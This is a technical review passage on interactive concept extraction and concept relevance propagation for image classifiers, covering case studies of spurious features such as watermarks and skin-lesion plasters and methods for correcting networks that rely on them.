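*Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents a system called ConceptExtract. A user marks a few examples of a visual concept, such as orange and black stripes, and the software learns to find more of them. It then measures how the concept relates to the network's predictions and errors. In an INV, by contrast, the software forms the groups before anyone sees them, and the players of Deep Reveal can only name the results. Zhao and colleagues have the user go first because image patches with similar activations don't always share anything a person would recognise.

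### From a few examples to a concept extractor

For an image classifier, the loop runs as follows.

1. **Cutting.** The software cuts each picture into about 12 super-pixels, irregular patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It uses rectangles instead when the surroundings of an object matter.
2. **Embedding.** It resizes each patch to the classifier's input size, fills the empty area with grey, runs the classifier and saves the activations at one chosen layer.
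3. **Browsing.** t-SNE arranges the patches on the screen so that those with similar activations are close together. The user can mark the patches that come from misclassified pictures, which makes clusters of errors easy to spot.
4. **Labelling.** The user picks four or five patches that show the concept and as many that do not.
5. **Training.** Random flips, rotations, blurring and similar changes turn these into 200 positive and 200 negative examples. A small network, the concept extractor, learns to tell them apart from their activations. It has one convolutional layer, max pooling and a sigmoid function, which converts its output to a number between 0 and 1. The classifier's own weights stay fixed.
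6. **Scoring.** The extractor gives every patch a confidence score, where 1 means that the patch certainly shows the concept.
7. **Repeating.** The user filters the patches by score, labels a few more and trains again. The loop ends when nearly all the patches with high scores show the concept and those with low or medium scores do not.

A round of training takes about 50 seconds on an older graphics card. The t-SNE layout matters less here than in INV because the extractor learns from the activations themselves. Distortion might hide a cluster from the user, but it cannot change what the extractor learns from the labels.

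The software then computes a TCAV score for the concept and each class. It also takes the 50 patches with the highest confidence, finds the pictures they came from, and tabulates how often the classifier confuses one class with another on those pictures.

### Choosing the next patches to label

Step 7 is a form of active learning, in which a learning system directs people's effort to the labels that should help it most. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes this as querying a person about the most informative or uncertain examples. The standard rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the patch whose score $p(x)$ is closest to 0.5:

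$$x^* = \arg\min_x |p(x)-0.5|$$

ConceptExtract looks instead for patches that the extractor classifies confidently but wrongly. If $y$ is the correct label, 1 or 0, these are the patches with the largest $|p(x)-y|$. The software cannot find them alone, because $y$ is unknown until someone looks at the patch. It provides the filter, and the user scans the high scores for patches that don't belong. (In one passage Zhao and colleagues refer to the errors of the "base model", but in their walkthrough the errors are the extractor's.)

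Negative patches with high scores can be very useful for training the extractor. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the extractor's output before the sigmoid is $p-y$, where $p$ is the patch's score and $y$ is its label (0 for a negative patch). A negative patch with a score of 0.95 therefore produces a gradient almost twice as large as a patch with a score of 0.5.

Suppose a user wants "orange and black stripes" and has labelled some tiger fur as positive and some sky as negative. The extractor sees only two features, the amount of striping $s$ and the amount of orange $o$, and its first round of training gives

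$$p=\sigma(s+6o-3),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

It relies mostly on colour, which was enough to separate tigers from sky. The user filters for scores above 0.75, sees an orange balloon and labels it negative. Suppose retraining then changes the formula to $p=\sigma(6s+2o-4)$.

| Patch | Striping | Orange | Score before the label | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger fur | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
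| Orange balloon | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Brick wall | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Grey tabby fur | 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The grey tabby replaces the balloon in the filtered view. The user now labels the tabby negative if they want only orange stripes, or positive if they have decided to accept any stripes. Uncertainty sampling would have picked the brick wall, and labelling that negative would have given less information about the difference between colour and stripes.

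The random changes in step 5 can work against the user's choice. They include turning patches grey, so some grey tiger fur enters the training set as a positive example of "orange and black stripes". This teaches the extractor to ignore colour, and may be why Zhao and colleagues' concept starts as "orange and black stripe" and ends up as just "stripes".

### Tigers, tench and sky

In the first case study, Zhao and colleagues examined ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet. They took 200 pictures from each of the ten classes where it did worst, including tench, tabby, tiger cat, tiger, balloon and church. A user noticed that patches with orange and black stripes often came from misclassified pictures, and trained an extractor for those stripes. TCAV then showed that stripes mattered for all three cat classes, and the network often confused these classes in pictures with stripes.

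The concept "human face" had a high TCAV score for tench, a kind of fish. An earlier study had found that a different network also relied on the people in pictures of tench, so Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training pictures, many of which show someone holding the fish. Bianchi and colleagues later found "person" in VGG-16, which supports this explanation.

The user also compared ResNet-101 with another network, DenseNet. DenseNet did better on pictures with faces and worse on pictures with sky, which suggested combining the two. Averaging their class probabilities gave an accuracy of 81.8% on the ten classes, against 80.5% for ResNet-101 and 80.0% for DenseNet. (These numbers are surprisingly high for ResNet-101's worst classes, since its accuracy over all 1,000 classes is 77.4%. They may count only the choice among the ten.)

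The comparison by concept is informative, but the combined network's accuracy isn't evidence for it, because averaging two good networks often raises accuracy anyway. The comparison also uses at most 50 pictures per concept, or about five per class if they are evenly spread.

The evidence about stripes is also partly circular. The user chose the concept because it appeared among the errors, then measured the errors on the same pictures, where even a chance cluster would tend to look important. Testing on new pictures would be fairer.

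### Lost cargo in the shade

The second case study, unlike the first, ends with a change to the network. The network labels every pixel of a road scene as road, lost cargo or background. Zhao and colleagues cut the scenes into over 4 million rectangular patches of three sizes and sampled 2,533 of them.

While browsing, a user noticed that the network sometimes missed cargo in a tree's shadow, and trained an extractor for "shadow". The network did worse on pictures with shadows than on pictures with other concepts, and the TCAV scores showed that shadow influenced all three labels. The researchers then added artificial shadows to the training pictures by darkening part of the cargo and blurring the shadow's edge, and trained the network further. They did the same with a second network, DeepLabV3+. The table gives the overlap between predicted and true regions, measured as the area they share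 divided by the total area they cover.

| Network | Road | Lost cargo | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-FCN | 75.8% | 50.6% | 95.4% |
| DenseNet-FCN with shadows | 83.6% | 53.1% | 96.8% |
| DeepLabV3+ | 82.8% | 57.4% | 96.8% |
| DeepLabV3+ with shadows | 82.8% | 58.6% | 96.8% |

Results for lost cargo improved in both networks, by 2.5 and 1.2 points, well above the reported standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3. This is the best evidence that a user's concept can lead to a useful repair. But the biggest gain was for road, even though the shadows fell on the cargo, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training. A control network with the same amount of extra training and no shadows would show how much. Zhao and colleagues report feedback from only one outside expert, a specialist in autonomous driving who watched a demonstration and thought the system could help collect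 difficult cases of this kind.

### How many labels an extractor needs

The road pictures come with detailed labels, such as "dog" and "bobby car" (a toy car), which the network had not used in training. Zhao and colleagues used these labels to measure precision, the share of the highest-scoring patches that show the concept. Their standard schedule has four rounds, with 10 positive and 10 negative examples in the first and 4 of each in the other three, or 44 labels in all.

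The ConceptExtract paper compared its hand-picked labeling with uncertainty sampling on the same schedule, with smaller numbers of hand-picked labels, and with an extractor trained on every patch. Hand-picked labels gave higher precision than uncertainty sampling for both concepts tested, even with only two positive and two negative examples per round. For "standard objects", labels for about 3% of the data gave a precision of 80% among the top 100 patches. "Bobby cars" were harder, and even the extractor trained on every patch fell below 50% precision beyond the top 50.

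People who picked the examples had also seen many other patches and could crop out the part that showed the concept. The experiment therefore measures the value of the whole interface, not of the selection rule alone. It also counts only labels and leaves out the time users spend looking for examples to label. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026), a survey of interactive systems, recommends that the software suggest what to label next so that users don't have to browse at random.

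Uncertainty can be a good guide to which labels to request when the scores are reliable. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) studies concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then compute the class from them. Its method, VH-CBM, predicts each concept from labelled pictures with similar embeddings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then requests labels for the most uncertain concepts, which worked better than choosing at random. With 340 labelled pictures of birds, its concept predictions reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 0.82 or 0.89, depending on the embedding. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.70 with the same number of labelled pictures and 0.86 when all the pictures were labelled.

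VH-CBM's probabilities were also much closer to the true frequencies than those of ordinary concept bottleneck models. An extractor trained on ten labels may not be this reliable, so its score of 0.5 could mean very little. But Debole and colleagues used labels already in the datasets instead of asking live experts, so their experiments don't show how people cope with the requests.

### Concepts that nobody thought to ask about

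ConceptExtract lets users define concepts that matter to them, such as "shadow". A shadow isn't an object or a class, and a method that groups feature maps by position would be unlikely to separate it from the cargo and the road it covers. However, the analysis includes only concepts that a user has created. Browsing helps, because someone who would never have thought of faces may notice them among the tench patches. But it wouldn't reveal how the network recognised zebras in De Santis and colleagues' experiment with letters, because the network relied on the absence of the other two letters, which a patch can't show.

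Filtering by high scores also hides patches that contain the concept but score low. The balloon in the example was easy to find because the extractor wrongly ranked it near the top. If the extractor misses stripes in dim light, those patches sit among thousands with low scores. *ProbeScout* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem in systems that show only the top of a ranking. Its system for searching image collections lets analysts also build sets from lower-ranked pictures by combining scores for separate attributes, then correct the ranking.

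Users may also not know exactly what they want. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) had people define subjective concepts such as "healthy food" by judging borderline pictures, for example a salad with a creamy dressing. A language model helped find these pictures because the classifier's confidence poorly predicted which ones people found ambiguous. In 18 sessions of 90 minutes, the resulting classifiers had F1 scores 7.5% higher than those from an automatic method and over 3% higher than those from definitions people refined by hand. ConceptExtract's users can also change their minds as new patches appear, but their earlier labels stay in the training set unless they remove them.

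*Concept-SAE* (2025) combines a way to test concepts chosen by users with an open-ended, automatic search for others. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

### One layer at a time

In each case study, ConceptExtract examines a single layer. In ResNet-101, this is the last convolutional layer, which has 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7. In the road network, it is the start of the decoder, which turns compressed features back into a full-size picture. Zhao and colleagues chose the smallest layers available, which saves storage and computing time.

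The system can therefore show that stripes matter near the end of ResNet-101, but not how earlier layers build stripes from edges and colours. An INV covers nine layers of VGG-16 but doesn't measure the links between them. Users could reuse their labels to train an extractor at every layer, because they label patches rather than activations. This would show at which layer a concept becomes easy to detect. *FastCAV* (2025) uses ease of detection to judge whether a layer has learned a concept.

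An extractor may also fail because the layer doesn't represent the concept well. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the road network's activations with those of VGG-16, precision among the top 50 patches rose from about 0.4 to 0.7 for bobby cars and from about 0.5 to 0.9 for dogs. The road network had only learned to tell cargo from road and background, which didn't require distinguishing a dog from a toy car. The VGG-16 extractor finds dogs better, but it doesn't help explain the road network.

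### Interaction with the network's own features

Other recent systems let users work directly with features the network has already learned. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes SemanticLens, which lets users search a model's components by meaning and change their activations. Slow computations run in advance, because users lose their train of thought if a response takes much more than a second. By that standard, ConceptExtract's 50-second training rounds are a serious interruption.

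*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) lets users split a feature that mixes two concepts. Its convolutional network classifies pictures by comparing their parts with learned prototypes, each produced by one filter. If a prototype responds to both birds' heads and wings, the user sorts the image patches that activate it most strongly into two groups. The software then copies the filter and trains one copy on each group, keeping the other filters fixed.

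The researchers tested this with 54 people, who each saw ten prototypes that an algorithm had picked as probably mixing concepts. After the split, participants rated 80–88% of the prototypes as more consistent, depending on the dataset. They agreed on how to sort 89% of bird patches but only 50% of pet patches, perhaps because the pet prototypes mixed more than two concepts. In a separate test where the algorithm sorted the patches itself, the average share of patches showing a prototype's most common bird part rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. People's judgement may therefore matter most where they disagree, but a single split can't satisfy everyone in those cases.

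More control does not necessarily make people feel that they understand a network better. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people static and interactive mock-ups of explanations for a bird classifier. Participants liked pointing at part of an explanation to see its name or location. Half found it overwhelming to edit the bird and watch the explanation change, although six used the edits to clear up a misunderstanding. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the static and interactive versions.

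## Concept Relevance Propagation: tracing one feature down the layers and correcting the model

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) measures how the features in one layer feed those in the next, which neither ConceptExtract nor an INV does. It works with channels, meaning single filters and their feature maps. For one picture, it shows which parts of the picture a channel responded to, how much the channel contributed to the classification, and which channels in the layer below fed it. The research group behind CRP has also used it to find features that a network should not rely on, and then to change the network.

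### Passing relevance back through the layers

CRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts with the logit and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions. It then divides each unit's share among that unit's inputs, and continues down to the pixels.

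Suppose unit $i$ has the activation $a_i$ and is connected to unit $j$ in the next layer by the weight $w_{ij}$. Its contribution to $j$ is $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$. If $j$ has relevance $R_j$, it passes back

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_h z_{hj}}\,R_j$$

and the relevance of $i$ is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it, $R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$.

In this example, a network has two lower-layer features, thin lines (activation 2) and fine texture (activation 1), and two higher-layer features, whiskers and fur. Each contribution in the table is an activation times a weight.

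| | To whiskers | To fur |
|---|---|---|
| Thin lines | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Fine texture | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Resulting activation | 5 | 4 |

The "cat" logit weights whiskers by 0.8 and fur by 1.5, so it is 0.8 × 5 + 1.5 × 4 = 10. Whiskers therefore get a relevance of 4 and fur gets 6. Thin lines supplied 4/5 of the whiskers activation and 1/4 of the fur activation, and the rest came from texture:

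$$R_{\text{lines}}=\tfrac45\times4+\tfrac14\times6=3.2+1.5=4.7,\qquad R_{\text{texture}}=\tfrac15\times4+\tfrac34\times6=0.8+4.5=5.3$$

The two values again add up to 10. Bach and colleagues define LRP by this conservation of relevance rather than by one formula, but they show that conservation alone is not enough. One rule that satisfies it assigns every input relevance with the same sign as the prediction, so it could never show evidence against a class.

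In this example, the rule gives the same result as multiplying activation by gradient. If the activation for thin lines rose by 1, the logit would rise by 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.35. Multiplying this gradient by the activation, 2, gives 4.7. The basic rule is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 4 and −3.9, its activation is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 becomes 40 for one input and −39 for the other. Researchers therefore use modified rules, often different ones for different layers. These make the heat maps more stable, but relevance scores then depend partly on the choice of rules.

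### Restricting the pass to one channel

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) add one step to LRP. When the backward pass reaches the chosen layer, the software sets the relevance of every channel to zero except the one under study, then continues down to the pixels. For channel $c$, each unit $i$ in the layer below receives

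$$R_i^{(c)}=\sum_{j\in c}\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_h z_{hj}}\,R_j$$

where $j$ runs over all the positions in the channel's feature map. In the example, a pass through whiskers alone gives 3.2 to thin lines and 0.8 to texture. A pass through fur gives 1.5 and 4.5. The two passes add up to the full result, just as INV's cluster maps add up to a Grad-CAM map, but here each part belongs to one channel.

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) can separate whiskers from fur on the cat's nose even though they overlap, but only if the network detects them with different channels.

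The total for each channel can also show that a dimmer feature in an ordinary heat map contributed more than a brighter one. In Achtibat and colleagues' picture of a dog, the eye is bright in the combined heat map, but the fur channel contributed more to the "dog" score. Fur covers a large area, so its relevance is spread thinly. For example, if the fur had a relevance of 6 over 600 pixels and the eye had 2 over 20 pixels, the eye would look ten times brighter (0.1 per pixel compared with 0.01) with a third of the total relevance.

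A layer has hundreds of channels, so the software ranks them by relevance and shows only the top few. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary heat map marked mainly the head. CRP found two channels for dots on the body, one for red spots, one for black eyes and one for stripes on the wings. The dotted texture mattered most. The researchers also divided the picture into small regions and coloured each by its most relevant channel. This showed that the red-spot channel had detected a red stripe in the tail feathers as well as the red patch on the head.

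### Choosing example pictures by relevance

A heat map for channel 210 shows where the channel mattered, but people still need to work out what it detects. They usually look at the pictures that activate it most, as Zeiler and Fergus did. Achtibat and colleagues argue that a strong activation may have no effect on the answer, so their method, Relevance Maximization, chooses the pictures in which the channel has the highest relevance. The software adds up the channel's relevance over all positions in each picture, or takes its highest value, and sorts the pictures by the result.

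Choosing example pictures by activation can give different results from choosing them by relevance. Suppose the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ from two features. In one picture the features are 5 and 6, so the output is 0 and neither feature has any relevance. In another they are 3 and 1, so the output is 2. To illustrate $x_1$, we would choose the first picture by activation and the second by relevance.

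One VGG-16 channel appeared to detect different things depending on whether its example pictures were chosen by activation or by relevance. The pictures that activated it most strongly showed brightly coloured cars and vegetables, and eight of the ten classes with the highest average activation were vehicles. The three classes with the highest relevance were alligator, limousine and crocodile. In the top alligator picture, the channel was the second most relevant in its layer, with 5.1% of the layer's relevance. In the top picture by activation, an ambulance, it ranked 27th, with 0.8%. The network seems to have used the channel largely for scaly grey textures, although bright cars activated it more strongly.

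Relevance also gave more consistent results than activation when the researchers varied the sorting rule. For another channel, the pictures with the highest total relevance, highest single relevance and highest total activation all had a sea theme, but those with the highest single activation mostly showed the legs of long-haired dogs.

This is a good reason to look at relevance in addition to activation. Pictures chosen by relevance show only what a channel does in the data at hand. A channel that responds to something rare could still affect a later prediction, and its activations might be the only warning. Achtibat and colleagues also suggest looking at both the pictures chosen by relevance and those chosen by activation.

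In either case, people have to find what the pictures have in common, and they can easily get it wrong. The researchers admit that in one set, a red spot on a bird's head and a blue spark on a drill distracted them. After they cropped the pictures and added CRP heat maps, they saw that the channel had responded to stripes on the bird's breast and to hair-like sparks beside the drill.

### Which lower channels feed a higher one

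To build a graph of features, the software starts with a channel in a higher layer and runs a backward pass through that channel alone. It adds up the relevance that arrives at each channel one layer down, ranks those channels by their totals, and draws lines to the highest-ranked ones. It can then repeat the process from each of those.

Achtibat and colleagues show such a graph for a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird. It starts with a channel in VGG-16's last convolutional layer that they named "animal on branch". The strongest channels in the two layers below include ones for horizontal wood, brown knobbly surfaces, colourful feathers and colourful threads. The graph shows that the branch and the plumage each supplied part of the later feature, a kind of link that the columns of an INV only suggest.

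An accurate graph needs several backward passes. Achtibat and colleagues point out that an ordinary pass adds together the relevance from all the channels above. In the small example, it gives thin lines a relevance of 4.7, which combines 3.2 from whiskers and 1.5 from fur. Only the pass through whiskers shows that thin lines supplied 80% of the relevance of whiskers.

A pass through "animal on branch" correctly ranks the channels directly below it, but the same problem occurs one layer further down. There, the pass has added together the relevance from all of those channels, so it can't show which of them depended on "colourful threads". To find out, the software has to run another pass that keeps only the top channel and one channel in the middle layer. A graph with two channels in the middle layer therefore takes three passes, and the number multiplies with every further layer.

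The graph also describes only one picture and leaves out most of the 512 channels in each layer. In another picture, different lower channels might activate "animal on branch". The links show how much each channel contributed to what the network did, but they don't predict the effect of removing a channel, so other methods measure links by ablation.

### Channels that look alike

CRP also helps judge methods that group similar feature maps. Achtibat and colleagues found four VGG-16 channels that all responded to buttons and keys. In a picture of a remote control, their activations covered similar areas. But the two channels for round buttons counted as evidence for "remote control", while the one for keyboard keys counted against it and the fourth had no effect. For a laptop, the roles were almost reversed.

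INV groups maps by where they are active, so it might have put these channels together. Its gradient weights would probably have removed the channel that counted against the class, but the viewer would then not learn that the network had detected keys and used them as evidence against the class.

### The watermark on the safe

Achtibat and colleagues used CRP to investigate an unwanted feature in a VGG-16 network. In a photograph of a safe, the heat map highlighted a band across the middle, which contained a faint watermark. They looked up the channels with the most relevance in that band. Based on their activation, these channels seemed to detect white strokes in general, but their relevance showed that the network mainly used them for written characters.

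They then switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another and recorded the network's confidence. The channels had helped, but the network could still recognise the safe without them. The heat map alone would not have shown this, because it doesn't mark what the network could have used instead.

Next, they searched for other classes in which one of these channels, number 361, had high relevance. They found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. Such watermarks are hard to see, so people checking the data could miss them. The same channel also helped the network recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads. Deleting the channel would remove a misleading clue for safes but also a useful one for pumas, so the researchers suggest correcting the network only for the affected classes.

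### A test with 125 people

To test whether people could use these explanations, Achtibat and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods. Participants saw explanations for pictures with the border and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction.

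| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The other two methods were LRP and SHAP. CRP's accuracy was significantly higher than that of every other method. It was also much higher than the 52% that Kim and colleagues' crowd workers achieved with saliency maps, although the tasks differ. Even with CRP, people wrongly blamed the border more than a quarter of the time.

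Participants rated CRP lowest for clarity. Those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, but did little better than guessing. If the researchers had collected only ratings, as Bianchi and colleagues did for INV, they would have ranked the methods very differently.

The size of the advantage is less certain than it appears from the figures. Achtibat and colleagues write that they chose 25 people per group so that the differences would become significant. If they kept recruiting until this happened, the significance tests are too optimistic. Their 2.4-point margin for the 89.1% also corresponds to about 170 independent answers, but 25 people could give that many answers only by responding several times each. Participants also knew which artefact to look for, and finding an unexpected one is harder, as the watermark shows.

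### From a rejected feature to a changed network

CRP can show a person that a network relies on something it should ignore, but like TCAV, it doesn't change the network. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) uses explanations to correct the network. Its main data are 25,331 pictures of skin lesions in eight classes, where the networks had learned to use plasters, rulers and pen marks. The process has four steps.

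1. **Reveal.** The software shows CRP examples for the network's channels. It can also cluster explanations of many pictures so that unusual ones stand out. A person decides whether a feature is an artefact, such as a plaster.
2. **Localise.** The example pictures or clusters supply pictures with the artefact, from which the software computes a concept activation vector, as in TCAV. It multiplies a picture's activations by this vector and passes the result back to the pixels with LRP. The heat map becomes a mask that marks the plaster.
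3. **Revise.** The researchers correct the network with the mask or the vector.
4. **Evaluate.** They cut plasters out of some pictures, paste them onto others, and measure accuracy again. If problems remain, they start over.

People therefore only have to judge a feature once, instead of outlining every plaster by hand. But the masks both guide some of the corrections and supply the plasters for the test, so if they regularly missed the edge of a plaster, neither step would reveal it.

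The second dataset, 12,611 X-rays of hands for estimating a child's age, had a less obvious artefact. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand to mark the side. All the hands are scaled to a similar size, so the letter looks larger next to a small child's hand, and the networks had learned to use it. This was visible in the CRP examples but not in the clusters.

### Four ways to correct a network

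Pahde and colleagues compare four corrections. Two use the mask. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) adds a penalty during further training whenever the logit is sensitive to pixels inside it. If $g$ contains the absolute gradients at the pixels and $M$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 elsewhere, the penalty is

$$\frac{g\cdot M}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert M\rVert}$$

If an image has two pixels with gradients of 3 and 4, and the mask covers the first, the penalty is 3/5 = 0.6. The penalty falls to zero when the first pixel's gradient does. Contextual Decomposition Explanation Penalization (CDEP) also penalises the model for using masked pixels, but it estimates their contribution from the forward pass instead of the gradient.

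The other two corrections use the concept vector. Projective ClArC (p-ClArC) does not change the weights. When the network processes a picture, p-ClArC shifts the activations along the artefact direction to the average for clean pictures. Augmentive ClArC (a-ClArC) trains the network further while shifting every picture's activations along the same direction to the average for pictures with the artefact, so that the artefact no longer helps to tell the classes apart.

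In the experiments, the researchers continued training only the last fully connected layers, for ten passes through the data. The next table gives accuracy on the skin pictures, first for plasters and then for the words "Clever Hans", an artefact the researchers added to 10% of the melanoma pictures. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's reactions.) "Inserted" means they pasted the artefact into the test pictures.

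| Network | Correction | Plaster inserted | Original pictures | Text inserted | Original pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | none | 71.5% | 80.1% | 19.1% | 86.9% |
| VGG-16 | RRR | 74.4% | 78.0% | 32.4% | 85.4% |
| VGG-16 | CDEP | 72.3% | 80.2% | 18.9% | 86.9% |
| VGG-16 | p-ClArC | 73.0% | 80.3% | 19.1% | 85.4% |
| VGG-16 | a-ClArC | 73.1% | 78.4% | 21.0% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-18 | none | 76.8% | 83.3% | 35.6% | 89.5% |
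| ResNet-18 | RRR | 77.1% | 83.4% | 75.7% | 84.8% |
| ResNet-18 | CDEP | 77.5% | 81.5% | 59.4% | 87.9% |
| ResNet-18 | p-ClArC | 75.9% | 82.5% | 34.4% | 89.1% |
| ResNet-18 | a-ClArC | 76.2% | 81.1% | 45.3% | 88.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | none | 80.1% | 85.4% | 30.2% | 90.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | RRR | 80.1% | 84.6% | 65.9% | 89.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | p-ClArC | 80.4% | 85.5% | 29.8% | 90.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | a-ClArC | 80.1% | 84.9% | 79.4% | 87.3% |

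The corrections can work when a network depends heavily on an artefact. With the text inserted, RRR more than doubled ResNet-18's accuracy, and a-ClArC raised EfficientNet-B0's from 30.2% to 79.4%. VGG-16's accuracy stayed low with every method. Pahde and colleagues think the text's signal in VGG-16 was too strong to correct by changing only the last layers.

For real plasters, the benefit is small. RRR raised VGG-16's accuracy by 2.9 points on pictures with plasters and lowered it by 2.1 points on the originals. The other two networks barely changed. The test set has about 2,500 pictures, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and many of these differences could be noise. Some of the remaining gap may also be unrelated to the network's reliance on plasters, because a pasted plaster can cover part of the lesion.

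Pahde and colleagues also measured how much of the heat map's relevance fell on the artefact, and the result often did not match the change in accuracy. For VGG-16 and plasters, RRR reduced this share from 45.5% to 14.3%, far more than it changed accuracy. For EfficientNet-B0 and the text, a-ClArC left the share at about 65% but fixed most of the errors. Accuracy with the artefact inserted is the better guide, because RRR trains the network to have small gradients on the artefact, and the heat map becomes cleaner partly as a direct result of that training.

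Pahde and colleagues then corrected VGG-16 for pen marks, plasters and rulers in turn, keeping the earlier penalties in place. Accuracy on images with the artefacts inserted rose by 0.6, 3.0 and 3.1 points respectively, while accuracy on the original images fell slightly, from 80.1% to 79.9%. No new artefacts appeared, but the researchers warn that they could if a correction retrains more of the network.

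### Removing something useful as well

For the hand X-rays, the researchers added the "Clever Hans" text to half of the pictures in the youngest age group. Correcting VGG-16 with p-ClArC raised its accuracy on pictures with the text inserted from 13.6% to 25.0%, but sharply reduced its accuracy on the original pictures, from 80.3% to 58.8%. With a-ClArC, the same network reached 64.7% on pictures with the text and 81.8% on the originals.

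A likely reason is that the concept vector captured more than the text. Only the youngest children's X-rays contained text, so a classifier that separates X-rays with text from the rest can also use the shape of a small child's hand. Shifting the activations along that direction would then hide signs of age too. Comparing X-rays of children in the same age group, with and without text, should give a vector less mixed with age. Deleting a channel carries the same risk on a smaller scale, as with the puma's whiskers.

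However, accuracy on the original test pictures can drop even if the correction has done no damage. These pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, so they probably contain the same misleading clues. If plasters are more common on harmless lesions, a network that stops using them will misclassify some lesions it previously got right only because of the plaster. Researchers need test pictures without the artefact to distinguish this effect from the loss of a useful feature.

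### SemanticLens

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) includes such a test, though its main aim is to spare people from inspecting channels one by one. For each unit of a network, SemanticLens collects the pictures that activate it most, typically 30, and uses CRP to crop each to the relevant part. CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as vectors in one shared space, turns the crops into vectors, which SemanticLens averages to get one vector per unit. A user can then type "watermark" and find the units whose vectors are closest to that of the word.

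People still decide which features the network is allowed to use. In one audit, Dreyer and colleagues listed valid and misleading features for the class "ox" and compared them with the units of a ResNet50. Units for palm trees, carts and Indian people mattered for the class, because many of the training pictures show farmers with ox-carts. To check this, they generated pictures with these features but no ox. The network's "ox" scores were easy to tell from those for real oxen when a picture had only one of the three features, but when it had all three, "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time. Testing each feature separately would have missed this weakness.

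The names still need checking. Dreyer and colleagues describe unit 179 in one layer as detecting long-furred animals on grass, but elsewhere list the same number as "Indian person". This may be a slip, or the unit may have both roles. SemanticLens also selects its examples by activation, which Achtibat and colleagues had found misleading for some channels. The system scores how coherent a set of examples looks, and in studies with over 218 participants these scores correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. That supports the scores, but a coherent set of examples can still give the wrong idea of what a unit does in the network.

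The most useful result for correcting a model comes from a VGG-16 network that detects melanoma. SemanticLens found units that respond to rulers, blue plasters and red skin, and CRP showed that the network relied on them. Dreyer and colleagues then tried removing 40 of the 512 units in the layer before the output and, as an alternative, retraining the network after taking out pictures with artefacts and pasting artefacts at random onto others.

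Both remedies improved accuracy on clean test pictures, with accuracy for melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. But removing the units left the network still highly sensitive to the artefacts. A reddish tint lowered its accuracy on the other lesions by more than 20 points. Only retraining greatly reduced this sensitivity. Deleting the units with suspicious names was not enough, probably because the remaining units carried much of the same information. Changing a unit's activations by hand, as in Labarta and colleagues' 2026 interactive version of SemanticLens, is a quick way to test what the unit does, but the melanoma result suggests that it will often fail to correct the model.

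Retraining depends on finding the affected pictures. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends the approach of Reveal to Revise to find more of them. It trains a concept vector on the first pictures found to contain an artefact, then uses it to score the pictures labelled artefact-free and find those the first search missed. These pictures improve the labels and the vector, much as each round of labelling improves an extractor in ConceptExtract.

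## Visual Concept Connectome and Granular Concept Circuits: measured links between layers

CRP links channels for one picture at a time. The Visual Concept Connectome draws a graph for a whole class. Granular Concept Circuits silences a channel and directly measures the effect on features in the next layer.

### Summit

*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) had already drawn each ImageNet class as a graph of channels in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). For every picture of the class, it takes the highest value in each channel's feature map and records the few channels with the largest values. It then counts how many pictures each channel was recorded for.

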